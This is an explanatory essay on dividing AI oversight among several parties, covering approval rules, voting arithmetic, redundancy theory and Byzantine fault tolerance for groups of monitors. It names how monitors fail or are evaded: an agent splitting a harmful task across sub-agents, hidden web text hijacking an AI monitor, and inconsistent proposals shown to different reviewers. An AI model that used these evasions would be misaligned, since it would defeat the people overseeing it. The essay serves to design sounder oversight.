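# Sharing AI oversight among many parties: when it makes AI safer and when it does not

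## What it means to share oversight of an AI system

Overseeing an AI system means keeping it safe while people build and use it, by watching what it does, deciding what it may do, stopping it, and finding out why something went wrong. A single party can do all of this, as when a developer tests its own model, decides alone when to release it and holds the only off switch. But several parties now often divide the work. Outside evaluators test models before release, government agencies ask for early access, and automated checks stand between an AI agent (a model that can run commands, edit files and send messages on a user's behalf) and the computer it acts on. An overseer is any person, organisation, AI model or program that does part of this work.

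Whether dividing the work makes a system safer depends a good deal on which part of it the overseers divide, and how.

### Four oversight functions

Overseers detect problems, approve actions or releases, investigate what has gone wrong, and stop the system when they must. Several parties can share any one of these functions while a single party handles the rest.

Detection is the easiest to share because the overseers don't have to agree. Any one of them can raise an alarm. Adding overseers usually means fewer missed problems but more false alarms. The improvement in detection can vanish, though, if each overseer sees only part of the activity. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes how this happens when one AI agent breaks a harmful task into parts and hands each part to a different sub-agent. The harm is visible only when the sub-agents' records are read together.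 A monitor that sees just one record would find nothing, even if it judged that record correctly.

Approval is harder because the overseers need a rule for combining their separate answers into one yes or no. Investigation depends less on such a rule than on access. Two investigators can publish different conclusions about the same incident with little harm, but neither can learn much without the logs. In July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, set out the questions that an outside investigation of an AI agent's misbehaviour should answer and the access it might require.

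Sharing the power to stop an AI system can mean that any one of several overseers can halt it alone or, nearly the opposite, that several must agree to halt it. The first arrangement is fast, but it lets one mistaken or malicious overseer shut down a harmless system. Requiring agreement prevents that but loses time in an emergency.

### Three levels

The smallest thing that overseers check is a single action by an agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the checks on Claude Code, its agent for writing software. One program scans whatever the agent reads, such as web pages and command output, for planted instructions that might hijack it, and attaches a warning when it finds any. A model called a classifier then decides whether to allow or block each risky action before it runs. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's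 explanations or the material the agent has read, so those can't sway it. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the decision goes to the human user.

One level up, oversight covers a whole model and the decision whether to release it. Anthropic ran most of the tests of its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models in-house, according to the system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a model. Outside evaluators also tested versions of the models, and their findings contributed to the launch decision. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists three jobs for outside evaluators: running their own tests, reviewing the company's methods, and trying out the model as subject experts. Reviewing methods matters when few people outside the big laboratories could repeat an experiment. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose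 weights anyone can download, it trained the model to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what an attacker might achieve. Outside assessors reviewed that procedure instead of rerunning it, and OpenAI changed it in response to their comments.

At the widest level, public authorities supervise a whole industry, sometimes with publicly licensed private bodies, usually called independent verification organisations in proposals. In the United States, for example, national-security agencies must build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities under an executive order of June 2026, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) examines. Under the same order, the government asks developers of models above a threshold for up to 30 days of access before anyone else gets them. That same month, OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at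 the Trump administration's request. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, as AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported.

In addition to federal supervision, Anthropic has obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It can be hard to find out how the supervisors divide the work. For example, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

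### Two errors and a rule for counting

An overseer who has to approve or block an AI system's action or release can make a wrong approval, which lets through something dangerous, or a wrong block, which refuses something safe. When n overseers judge the same action or release, a k-of-n rule lets it go ahead once k of them approve. For example, a 2-of-2 rule requires both overseers to approve, while a 1-of-2 rule requires only one.

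Figures from Claude Code show how much the choice of k can matter. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, a plainly dangerous command replaced one routine permission request. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both refused 137 and both allowed 110.

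If Anthropic had combined the two overseers and required both to approve a command, 110 dangerous commands (10.4%) would have gotten through. If approval from either one had been enough, 916 (87%) would have. The overseers and commands are the same in both cases, so the roughly eightfold difference comes entirely from the approval rule.

The figures also show that adding an overseer can add little safety. The classifier alone would have let through 116 commands, and also requiring a human's approval would have stopped only six of them. The classifier provided nearly all the protection here, though the testers were handling code that was not theirs and may have cared less about it than an owner would.

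That study tested only dangerous commands, so it did not measure how often the classifier wrongly blocks safe ones. The classifier has two stages. A quick filter, tuned to be suspicious, clears most actions and sends the rest to a slower stage that reasons before deciding. An action runs if either stage clears it, which makes this a 1-of-2 rule. In Anthropic's tests, the second chance at approval greatly reduced wrong blocks but more than doubled the share of unauthorised actions let through. On 10,000 ordinary actions from its own staff's sessions, the quick filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together 0.4%. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the filter alone let through 6.6% and the two stages together 17%.

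Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious each kind of error is. In Claude Code, a wrong block usually means the agent has to make one more attempt. Blocking the release of a safe model is much more serious, and approving a dangerous one may be impossible to undo.

### How an overseer fails

Some overseers fail by giving no answer, because they are offline, short of time or without access. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 but did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Under a k-of-n rule, an absent overseer has the same effect as one who refuses. If the rule is 4-of-5, two absences block every release, safe or not. A designer can avoid this by counting only the overseers who respond, but then whoever controls access to the model also controls whose votes count.

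Others do their work but make honest mistakes. These can come from tiredness. The testers in the Claude Code study refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts. Mistakes can also come from limited evidence. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 using remote access to the model and some information from Anthropic. For its broader view of the company, it refers readers to a later assessment that drew on far more internal material.

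The remaining kind of failure is dishonesty or compromise. A reviewer takes a bribe, a thief uses a reviewer's password, or hidden text on a web page hijacks an AI monitor. Using AI models as overseers does not remove this danger because, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out, the monitoring agents are open to the same risks as the agents they watch. A compromised overseer does more damage than a careless one that makes the same number of mistakes, because careless mistakes are not targeted, while someone who controls an overseer can save a wrong approval for the case where it matters most.

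### The dispute over sharing

Advocates of sharing worry above all about a single point of failure, meaning one part that can bring down the whole arrangement if it fails. The Federation of American Scientists makes this complaint about the June executive order, which lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard for which models need vetting and decide which models meet it. That leaves no outside party with the right expertise in a position to catch a mistake. OpenAI gives a related reason for bringing in outsiders, saying they protect the company against blind spots and against confirming what it already believes.

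Sharing oversight may also protect against capture, which happens when an overseer comes to serve the interests of the party it oversees. Three overseers should be harder to win over than one, at least if they do not all depend on the same source of funding. The Federation wants federally funded research centres to act as assessors because they do not depend on developers' funding. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likewise recommends that evaluators hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

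Critics of shared oversight, however, can raise concerns about responsibility, speed and security. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that someone identifiable should answer for each AI agent. Having five approvers makes that harder, because each can blame the other four. AI overseers may have a similar weakness, since the report lists as a risk that language models in a group tend to go along with the consensus instead of checking for themselves.

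Reid and colleagues observe that a failure among agents can spread faster than a human can step in, and every extra approval adds to the delay. The Federation concedes that its additional assessor would require time and resources. It thinks these demands are manageable because the research centres already have government contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

Sharing access also creates a security risk, because each outsider with access to an unreleased model gives attackers another way to steal it. METR reported two incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, so the incidents show that attackers have targeted an evaluator but are not evidence of losses.

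The answer to this dispute probably differs across the four functions. Delay can be fatal when someone has to stop a system, but it hardly matters in an investigation that runs for months. Security risk comes from access, so a committee that reads a report adds much less risk than an evaluator who holds a model without safeguards. The benefits also vary. Reid and colleagues note that agents built from one specification can all have the same flaw, in which case ten copies of a monitor may be little more useful than one.

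### The five-reviewer release decision

In a hypothetical example, a company has finished a new model and wants to release it. Five reviewers vote on whether to allow the release: the company's internal safety team, a committee of its board, two outside evaluators and a government institute. Each has one vote, to approve or refuse, and bases it on the evidence it has.

| Reviewer | What it sees | What it may do besides vote |
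|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | All test results, every version of the model including one without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, and records of incidents inside the company | Run any test; take the model offline at once |
| Board committee | The safety team's written risk assessment and the outside evaluators' reports | Demand more evidence; order the company to keep the model offline |
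| First outside evaluator | The final model and the version without safeguards, which it tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks | Publish its findings after the company has checked them for confidential information |
| Second outside evaluator | The final model with its raw reasoning, and staff answers to a questionnaire; it tests whether the model deceives its overseers or evades controls | Publish on the same terms |
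| Government institute | The final model, for 30 days before release, and the results of its own classified tests, which the other four do not receive | Question the company after an incident |

Most of these details have real counterparts. For METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. Companies also limit what evaluators publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that was most important to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The government institute resembles the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the recently renamed US body that began as the AI Safety Institute. It now has a 600-question test of chemistry risks for models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes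 first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

The example differs from current practice mainly in giving outside evaluators a vote. At Anthropic and OpenAI, they inform the decision to release a model but do not vote on it. All five votes in the example count equally, even though the reviewers differ in independence and power. The board committee does no testing of its own, so if the safety team misreads a result, the committee will probably misread it too. Only the two reviewers inside the company can take the model offline. The company also still has to decide how many of the five approvals a release needs.

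## Deciding how many approvals to require

It is easiest to decide how many approvals to require when reviewers are honest and err independently, meaning that one reviewer's mistake about a model doesn't change the chance that the next reviewer will make it too. Real reviewers share blind spots, so a group's reliability is usually lower than the figures below. But the simple case separates the effect of the approval rule from the effect of the reviewers.

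### Counting votes

Suppose each of n overseers approves a model with probability p. The chance that one particular set of j overseers approves while the other n − j refuse is pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ. There are C(n, j) such sets, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j things out of n. Under a k-of-n rule, the chance of release is therefore the sum of

C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

over every j from k to n.

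Now suppose that each of the five reviewers in the release example errs 10% of the time in either direction. Each approves a dangerous model with probability 0.1 and a safe one with probability 0.9. If the company requires three approvals, a dangerous model gets out only when at least three reviewers err at once. Exactly three do so with probability 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081, exactly four with probability 0.00045, and all five with probability 0.00001. The total is about 0.86%. The same sum for the other rules gives this table:

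| Approvals required | Wrong approvals (share of dangerous models) | Wrong blocks (share of safe models) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A single reviewer would approve 10% of unsafe models and block 10% of safe ones. Requiring approval from all five reviewers makes wrong approvals ten thousand times rarer, but it also blocks about four times as many safe models.

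Adding reviewers without changing the approval rule reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If a company always requires three approvals, three reviewers wrongly approve 0.1% of dangerous models and wrongly block 27% of safe ones. Seven reviewers wrongly approve 2.6% and wrongly block 0.02%, because each added reviewer is another chance to get the third approval. If the company instead requires unanimity, each added reviewer can veto a model, and seven reviewers block 52% of safe ones. Both errors fall only if the number of required approvals rises with the number of reviewers, but more slowly. A majority of three reviewers errs 2.8% of the time in each direction, a majority of five 0.86% and a majority of seven 0.27%. So when a company announces an extra evaluator, outsiders can't tell which kind of error became more common unless it also says how many approvals it now requires.

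### When one error costs more

Requiring three of five approvals is the best rule here if the two errors are equally bad and if safe and dangerous models are equally common. Neither condition is likely to hold for a release decision.

Each of these reviewers is nine times as likely to approve a safe model as a dangerous one (0.9 against 0.1), so each approval multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine, and each refusal divides them by nine. If half the models that reach a vote are dangerous, the odds that a model is safe are 9 to 1 after a 3–2 vote in favour and 729 to 1 after a 4–1 vote. If a wrong approval does 100 times as much harm as a wrong block, the company should release a model only when those odds are better than 100 to 1, so it should require four approvals.

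Fewer approvals are needed when dangerous models are rare. If one model in 100 is dangerous, the odds that a model is safe are 99 to 1 before anyone votes, and a 3–2 vote to approve raises them to 891 to 1, which is more than enough to approve it. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, even two approvals against three refusals leave odds of 111 to 1. The next table gives the expected loss from 1,000 decisions, counting each wrong block as 1 and each wrong approval as 100.

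| Approvals required | Half of models dangerous | One in 100 dangerous | One in 1,000 dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 20,476 | 410 | 41 |
| 2 of 5 | 4,073 | 82 | 8.6 |
| 3 of 5 | 432 | 17 | 9.4 |
| 4 of 5 | 64 | 81 | 81 |
| 5 of 5 | 205 | 405 | 409 |

The last column implies that a company should release a model even when three of its five reviewers want to block it. The arithmetic is right, but the improvement over a 3-of-5 rule is tiny and depends on knowing that dangerous models really are that rare, which nobody knows about a new generation of AI models. A 4-of-5 rule is much less sensitive to the guess. Its loss is between 46 and 82 per 1,000 decisions whatever the share of dangerous models, while the loss from a 3-of-5 rule ranges from 9 to 856. That seems a good reason to require four approvals for a release that nobody can take back.

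The balance is different for an agent's everyday actions because most of them are harmless. The second stage of Claude Code's classifier cut the rate of wrong blocks by about 8 percentage points and raised the rate of wrong approvals by about 10. If one action in 10,000 exceeds what the user authorised, the second stage is worthwhile as long as a wrong approval is less than roughly 8,000 times as harmful as a wrong block. This is a rough guide because the sample of unauthorised actions was small.

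Voting rules also stop helping when a wrong approval is bad enough compared with a wrong block. Five approvals multiply the odds that a model is safe by 59,049. If half of all models are dangerous and a wrong approval is 100,000 times as bad as a wrong block, even a unanimous vote doesn't justify release, and the company needs better tests or more reviewers.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

Economists worked out much of this theory for investment projects. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared two extreme ways of organising reviewers who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, every level must approve a project. In a polyarchy, any reviewer can approve a project alone, and a project that one reviewer refuses can go to another. If two reviewers each err independently 10% of the time, a hierarchy accepts 1% of bad projects and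 rejects 19% of good ones, while a polyarchy accepts 19% of bad projects and rejects 1% of good ones.

The structure may also change how each unit judges projects. In one version of the model, a unit sees a noisy estimate of a project's value and approves the project if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Units in a polyarchy could offset some of its leniency by setting a higher threshold.

Committees, in which everyone judges every project at once and k can take any value, came two years later. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, summarised the stakes in one number, β: the share of bad projects times the loss from accepting one, divided by the share of good projects times the gain from accepting one. Let q be how many times likelier a member is to approve a good project than a bad one, and r the same ratio for refusals. Raising the requirement from k − 1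 approvals to k then pays when

β ≥ qᵏ⁻¹ × rⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹.

For the five reviewers, q is 9 and r is 1/9. Requiring a fourth approval is worthwhile once β reaches 9, and a fifth once β reaches 729. This is the general form of the odds calculation above.

k should be larger when the mix of projects is worse or the committee is larger. It should grow more slowly than the committee, and half as fast if members make both errors equally often. When β is 100 and members make each error 10% of the time, the best rules are 3 of 3, 4 of 5, 5 of 7 and 12 of 21, so the required share falls towards a bare majority. More accurate reviewers also lower the required share. If each member of a committee of five erred only 0.5% of the time, three approvals would be enough at the same β.

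The number of approvals to require also depends on which kind of error reviewers make more often. Suppose each of the five reviewers refuses 30% of safe models and approves only 1% of dangerous ones. A 3-of-5 rule would block 16% of safe models. A 2-of-5 rule would block only 3% and let through just 0.1% of dangerous ones, and it would still have the lower expected loss with β at 100. A company that recruits strict reviewers is therefore being too cautious if it also requires near-unanimity.

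Hierarchies and polyarchies need fewer reviews than committees, because a project can be rejected or approved early. A committee of five always carries out five reviews. With 10% errors, a five-level hierarchy needs on average 1.1 reviews of a dangerous model, since the first level usually stops it, and 4.1 of a safe one. For a five-unit polyarchy, these numbers are reversed. But hierarchies and polyarchies can take longer, because their reviews happen one after another, while a committee's can happen at the same time. If each reviewer took 30 days, a committee could approve a model in 30 days, but a five-level hierarchy would need 150. As Sah and Stiglitz note, a delay can reduce a project's value when competitors are racing to the same goal, as AI developers often are.

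The model assumes that members have the same goal and equal ability, that the designer knows β, and that each member shares only a vote to approve or refuse. The last assumption fits the five-reviewer decision badly. If the government institute's classified tests produced a dangerous result, four reviewers who didn't know about it could outvote the institute under a 4-of-5 rule. The company should find out the reason for a lone refusal, as far as secrecy allows, before counting it as a probable mistake.

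The model also assumes that error rates stay the same whatever k is. Sah and Stiglitz defend this by showing that, if members are right more often than not about both kinds of project, each does better by voting with the evidence than against it, whatever the others do. But this compares only those two ways of voting, and leaves out a reviewer who stops looking hard and approves everything because they expect four other people to catch any problem.

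### The case for duplicate agencies

Governments face a similar choice when two agencies do the same job. In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau argued against the usual instinct to merge them. The paper opens with a flight on an airliner whose rudder was impaired, which the pilot landed by using other features of the aircraft. Landau explained that a commercial airliner is "a very redundant system", and he thought public agencies should have more redundancy too.

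Jonathan Bendor's book *Parallel Systems*, which Farnam Street quotes, gives the example of a car with two independent brake circuits that each fail one time in ten. Both fail together one time in 100, and a third such circuit would reduce that to one in 1,000. Adding spare parts is therefore often a cheaper way to make a system reliable than perfecting each part. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) contrasts this redundancy with the budgeting system of US defence secretary Robert McNamara, which was meant to find overlapping weapons projects, such as separate Navy and Air Force fighters, and keep only the best one.

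Landau also argued that an organisation with the absolute minimum of parts could not detect its own errors (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021). This argument may matter more for AI oversight. If only one laboratory tests whether a model can help with weapons, for example, there is no second result to compare with the first.

Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The Arrogance of Optimism*, went further and called efficiency the most pernicious doctrine in public administration. One of their examples is Chrysler, which saved money by keeping no stock of parts. A strike then idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike. They recommend adding spare capacity only where independent experts find that a failure could destroy a whole programme, much as a Boeing 747 carries three navigation systems. They also accept that there is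 an optimal amount to spend on reliability.

### Series, parallel and the Challenger disaster

In the brake example, the only failure is the car not stopping. An approval process can fail in two ways, by approving something it should reject or rejecting something it should approve, and an extra approver can make one error less likely and the other more likely. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's theory to cover both errors and applied it to NASA before and after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven.

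Approvers are in series when a decision has to pass through all of them, as in a hierarchy, and in parallel when passing through any one is enough, as in a polyarchy. Adding a second approver in parallel protects against needless delay but makes a reckless launch more likely, while adding one in series does the opposite. "More redundancy" is therefore not a safety policy unless it specifies whether the extra approver is added in series or in parallel.

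A shuttle launch needed approval at several successive levels, from the contractors up to NASA headquarters, so the checks were mostly in series. If each check independently errs 10% of the time, going from five checks to three would cut needless delays from 41% of safe launches to 27%, but it would make approval of an unsafe launch a hundred times more likely. Landau and Chisholm think NASA made this kind of trade, and that its turn towards efficiency "virtually guaranteed" the disaster. That is a strong claim to make with hindsight, because we can't tell from a single accident how often the old or the new structure would have approved an unsafe launch.

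Another problem, besides the number of levels, was that the people carrying out the later checks lacked the evidence that would have made those checks useful. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets argued against flying in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and the officials who made the final decision did not know about the objection.

Earlier successes weakened the checks too. An appendix to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes how reviewers often accepted a known risk because the shuttle had flown with it before and survived. Wrong approvals are generally harder to notice than wrong blocks, which annoy people at once. A wrong approval that happens to cause no harm looks like a correct one, and reviewers can learn the wrong lesson from it.

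After an accident, organizations face pressure to add checks, which makes them more likely to block something safe. Heimann's later book compares NASA with the US Food and Drug Administration, whose political superiors told it both to avoid major accidents and not to delay important new drugs. For people with AIDS before good treatments existed, wrongly blocking a drug could be as deadly as wrongly approving one. Withholding a safe AI model can also harm people, although they are harder to identify.

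### When a second agency makes the first work less

So far we have assumed that each overseer works just as hard however many others there are. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) drops this assumption. In its game-theoretic model, a political principal, such as a legislature, decides how many agencies to give a task. The agencies choose their own policies or levels of effort, and their goals may differ from the principal's.

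In Ting's model, duplication can help the principal when the agencies' aims differ from the principal's. It helps less if even one agency has aims close to the principal's, and several agencies may then achieve less than one would alone, because each can leave the work to the others. A principal that can take the job away from the first agency may also not need a second.

For AI oversight, this suggests considering who the existing evaluators are before adding more. If a government distrusts every available evaluator, it may be sensible to appoint several. If it already has one that cares a lot about safety, adding a second could give the first a reason to be less careful.

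In *Redundancy and Reliability*, Cheng (2005) considers a team whose members each watch a system for errors. If they all miss one, the system crashes and each member is punished. Watching carefully takes effort, which each member weighs against the risk of punishment. Every new member makes it more likely that somebody else will catch the error, so everyone puts in less effort.

Whether extra monitors make the team as a whole better depends on how quickly the effort required rises as a monitor nears perfection. If halving a monitor's miss rate always takes the same amount of extra effort, Cheng's equations imply that team size makes no difference. For example, if a lone monitor misses 10% of errors, two monitors who work as hard as each other will each miss 32%, and five will each miss 63%, but the team will still miss 10%. Extra monitors improve the team if each halving takes more effort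 than the one before, and make it worse if each takes less.

Both results are theoretical, and the model leaves out professional pride and legal duties, which may keep monitors working hard whatever their colleagues do. Psychologists, however, have tested directly whether people slacken in groups. Designers can still use Cheng's condition by checking whether each overseer's own miss rate rose after the others joined. Monitoring software that runs at a fixed setting does not slacken in this way, though the people who review its alarms might.

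Duplication also burdens those being overseen. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues studied public-private partnerships in China and found that contractors' regulatory compliance costs rose, though not linearly, with redundancy among the agencies involved. An AI developer that has to answer five overlapping questionnaires may have less staff time for its own tests.

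### A rule for each oversight function

The best rule depends on which error is worse and how easily someone can correct it, so using the same k for every decision is probably wrong for some of them. The percentages below again assume five independent overseers who each err 10% of the time.

| Oversight function | Rule that suits it | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a problem | Any one overseer can raise an alarm | All five miss a problem only 0.001% of the time. At least one raises a false alarm in 41% of harmless cases, so an alarm should start a quick check and not an automatic shutdown. |
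| Approving a routine, reversible action | One approval is enough, with a second review after a refusal | Dangerous actions are rare and a wrong block wastes time. The second review happens only when the first reviewer refuses. |
| Approving a release | More than a bare majority, such as 4 of 5, with a hearing for any refusal | A wrong approval may be permanent, and the cost of this rule changes little if the guess about how many models are dangerous is wrong. Unanimity would block 41% of safe models. |
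| Investigating | No vote; two or more investigators report separately | A vote could bury a correct minority finding. Separate reports give readers something to compare, and delay matters less than in the other functions. |
| Stopping the system | Any one of a few authorised overseers can stop it; restarting takes several approvals | A mistaken stop is usually short, while a late one may do lasting harm. |

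## Tolerating dishonest or compromised overseers

The error rates for the five-reviewer release decision change sharply if some reviewers are dishonest. The table below assumes that honest reviewers still err independently 10% of the time, while dishonest ones always approve dangerous models and refuse safe ones.

| Approvals required | Dishonest reviewers | Wrong approvals (share of dangerous models) | Wrong blocks (share of safe models) |
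|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 27% | 27% |
| 4 of 5 | 0 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 1 | 0.37% | 34% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 2.8% | 100% |

If three of five reviewers must approve a release, two dishonest reviewers can get a dangerous model released when just one honest reviewer approves it by mistake. Requiring four approvals means two honest reviewers would have to make that mistake, but it also lets the two dishonest reviewers block any release.

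Even these figures assume that all five members vote on the same proposal and learn the true count. But a dishonest member might also lie about what others said, or tell different members different things. In computer science, a Byzantine fault is a failure in which a member may behave in any way. Byzantine fault tolerance is a group's ability to reach correct decisions even when a limited number of its members have such faults.

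### Three generals and four

The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which uses a puzzle about an army to describe unreliable computers. Several divisions of the army surround a city. Their generals can communicate only by messenger, and some of them are traitors. One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

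Three generals can't reliably agree on a plan if one is a traitor. Suppose a loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack, but the second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant has heard "attack" from the commander and "retreat" from his colleague. He has to attack, because the commander is loyal.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat, and the second honestly reports his order to the first. The first lieutenant hears the same two messages as before, so he attacks again. The second has heard "retreat" from the commander and "attack" from the first, and by the same reasoning he must obey the commander and retreat. The two loyal lieutenants now do opposite things. A cleverer rule wouldn't prevent this, because a lieutenant can act only on what he hears.

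A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders he has, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has the commander's true order twice, once directly and once from the other loyal lieutenant. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three orders, so they make the same decision. In a note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport credits Shostak with the original four-member solution and Pease with extending it to larger groups.

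Larger groups also need more than two-thirds of their members to be loyal. Suppose a method let six generals tolerate two traitors. Three generals could use it by each playing two of the six parts. One traitor among the three would control only two parts, which the method tolerates, so three generals could tolerate one traitor, which is impossible. The same argument shows that tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals.

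### Overlapping quorums

Counting votes gives the same bound and shows how many approvals to require. Suppose a group has n members, of whom up to f are faulty, and acts once a quorum of q members approves.

The honest members must be able to form a quorum by themselves, because the faulty ones may never answer. That means the quorum size q can be at most n − f.

The group must also never approve two conflicting proposals. Any two quorums of q members share at least 2q − n members. This overlap must be at least f + 1 so that it includes an honest member, who won't approve both proposals. Setting q to n − f, its largest possible value, gives n − 2f ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1.

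A group of exactly 3f + 1 members can tolerate f faulty ones with a quorum of 2f + 1. Four members can tolerate one fault with quorums of three, and seven can tolerate two with quorums of five. Five members can still tolerate only one, and they need quorums of four because two groups of three might have only one member in common, who could be the liar.

The MIT lecture notes *Security* (2024) show how smaller quorums can fail. Three servers, one of them dishonest, store a grade, and a reader trusts any answer that two of them give. Someone changes the grade from A to B, but one honest server misses the change. When that server and the dishonest one both report an A, the reader believes them. If overseers keep a shared record of which AI models have lost their approval, the same failure could make one of those models still appear approved.

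### When everyone sees the same proposal

A group needs fewer members to tolerate dishonest ones if a trusted gateway sits between the group and whoever makes the proposal. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) describes such a gateway for monitors that check an AI agent's actions, such as payments, before they run. The gateway receives one copy of the proposed action and forwards it to every monitor, so the agent can't show different actions to different monitors. It then collects the monitors' verdicts, which are signed so that no monitor can forge another's.

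If the check has a right answer that every honest overseer will find, 2f + 1 overseers are enough to tolerate up to f dishonest or compromised ones. Any proposal with f + 1 approvals has at least one from an honest overseer, so it is safe. And since at least f + 1 overseers are honest, they can approve a safe proposal even if everyone else refuses or stays silent.

A group of only 2f overseers cannot reliably tolerate f dishonest ones. If two of four are dishonest, a 2–2 split could mean that the honest pair approved a safe model or that the dishonest pair approved a dangerous one, and the gateway cannot distinguish these cases. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) gives a similar result for AI agents that share control of an outcome, in which oversight by k + 1 agents protects against k that collude.

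| Overseers | Dishonest overseers tolerated with a gateway | Approvals needed with a gateway | Dishonest overseers tolerated without one | Approvals needed without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Five reviewers can therefore tolerate two dishonest members with a gateway and one without. But under a 3-of-5 rule, three approvals guarantee only that at least one honest reviewer agreed. Honest reviewers make mistakes, so two dishonest reviewers could get 27% of dangerous models released. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) emphasises that the bound also gives no protection against overseers who follow the protocol but are wrong at the same time.

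The smaller bound applies to questions of fact, such as whether a payment matches an order. When honest overseers may reasonably disagree, Zanolini again requires more than 3f overseers. Whether a model's risks are acceptable is often a question on which they may disagree.

The gateway is also a single point of failure, and Zanolini assumes that nobody has compromised it. A compromised gateway could collect approvals for one AI model and release another, or block a safe model by discarding its approvals.

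Computer engineers reduce this danger by making the trusted part very small. In *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* (2021), the trusted part is a protected counter that numbers each proposal, so a member can't send different proposals for the same step. *uBFT* (2022) explains that the trusted part may crash but must never give false information, which is easier to believe of a small, simple component.

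An AI company could do something similar with a fingerprint, a short code computed from a model's weights that changes if the weights do. Each reviewer would include the fingerprint in a signed verdict, and anyone with access to the weights could check whether the released model is the one the reviewers approved.

Parties given the same source may still read different things from it. Lamport and colleagues give the example of processors connected to one wire, where some can read a weak signal as a 0 and others as a 1. If the source itself is wrong, agreeing on what it contains won't correct it.

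### Inconsistent messages and late ones

Suppose the company in the five-reviewer example wants to release a risky model to everyone. It tells two reviewers that they are voting on a limited release to a few trusted customers, and falsely tells two others that the model has new safeguards. All four approve what they think is the proposal, and the company announces that it has the four approvals it needs. None of the reviewers lied or misjudged the evidence they had, but none of them approved the release that took place.

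Reviewers can guard against a party that tells them different things by sharing what they have heard before their votes count. Unforgeable signatures strengthen this defence. Two lieutenants who compare a commander's conflicting signed orders know that he is the traitor, so three generals are enough to withstand one traitor. A confidentiality agreement that forbids two evaluators from discussing what a developer sent them would remove this protection.

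The signature solution also depends on timing, because each lieutenant must know when no more messages will arrive. If messages can be late by any amount, the group needs 3f + 1 members again, even with signatures. Hardware that prevents inconsistent messages can lower this number for some tasks. But according to *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* (2021), without timing guarantees it can't do so if the group must settle on a value that an honest member proposed.

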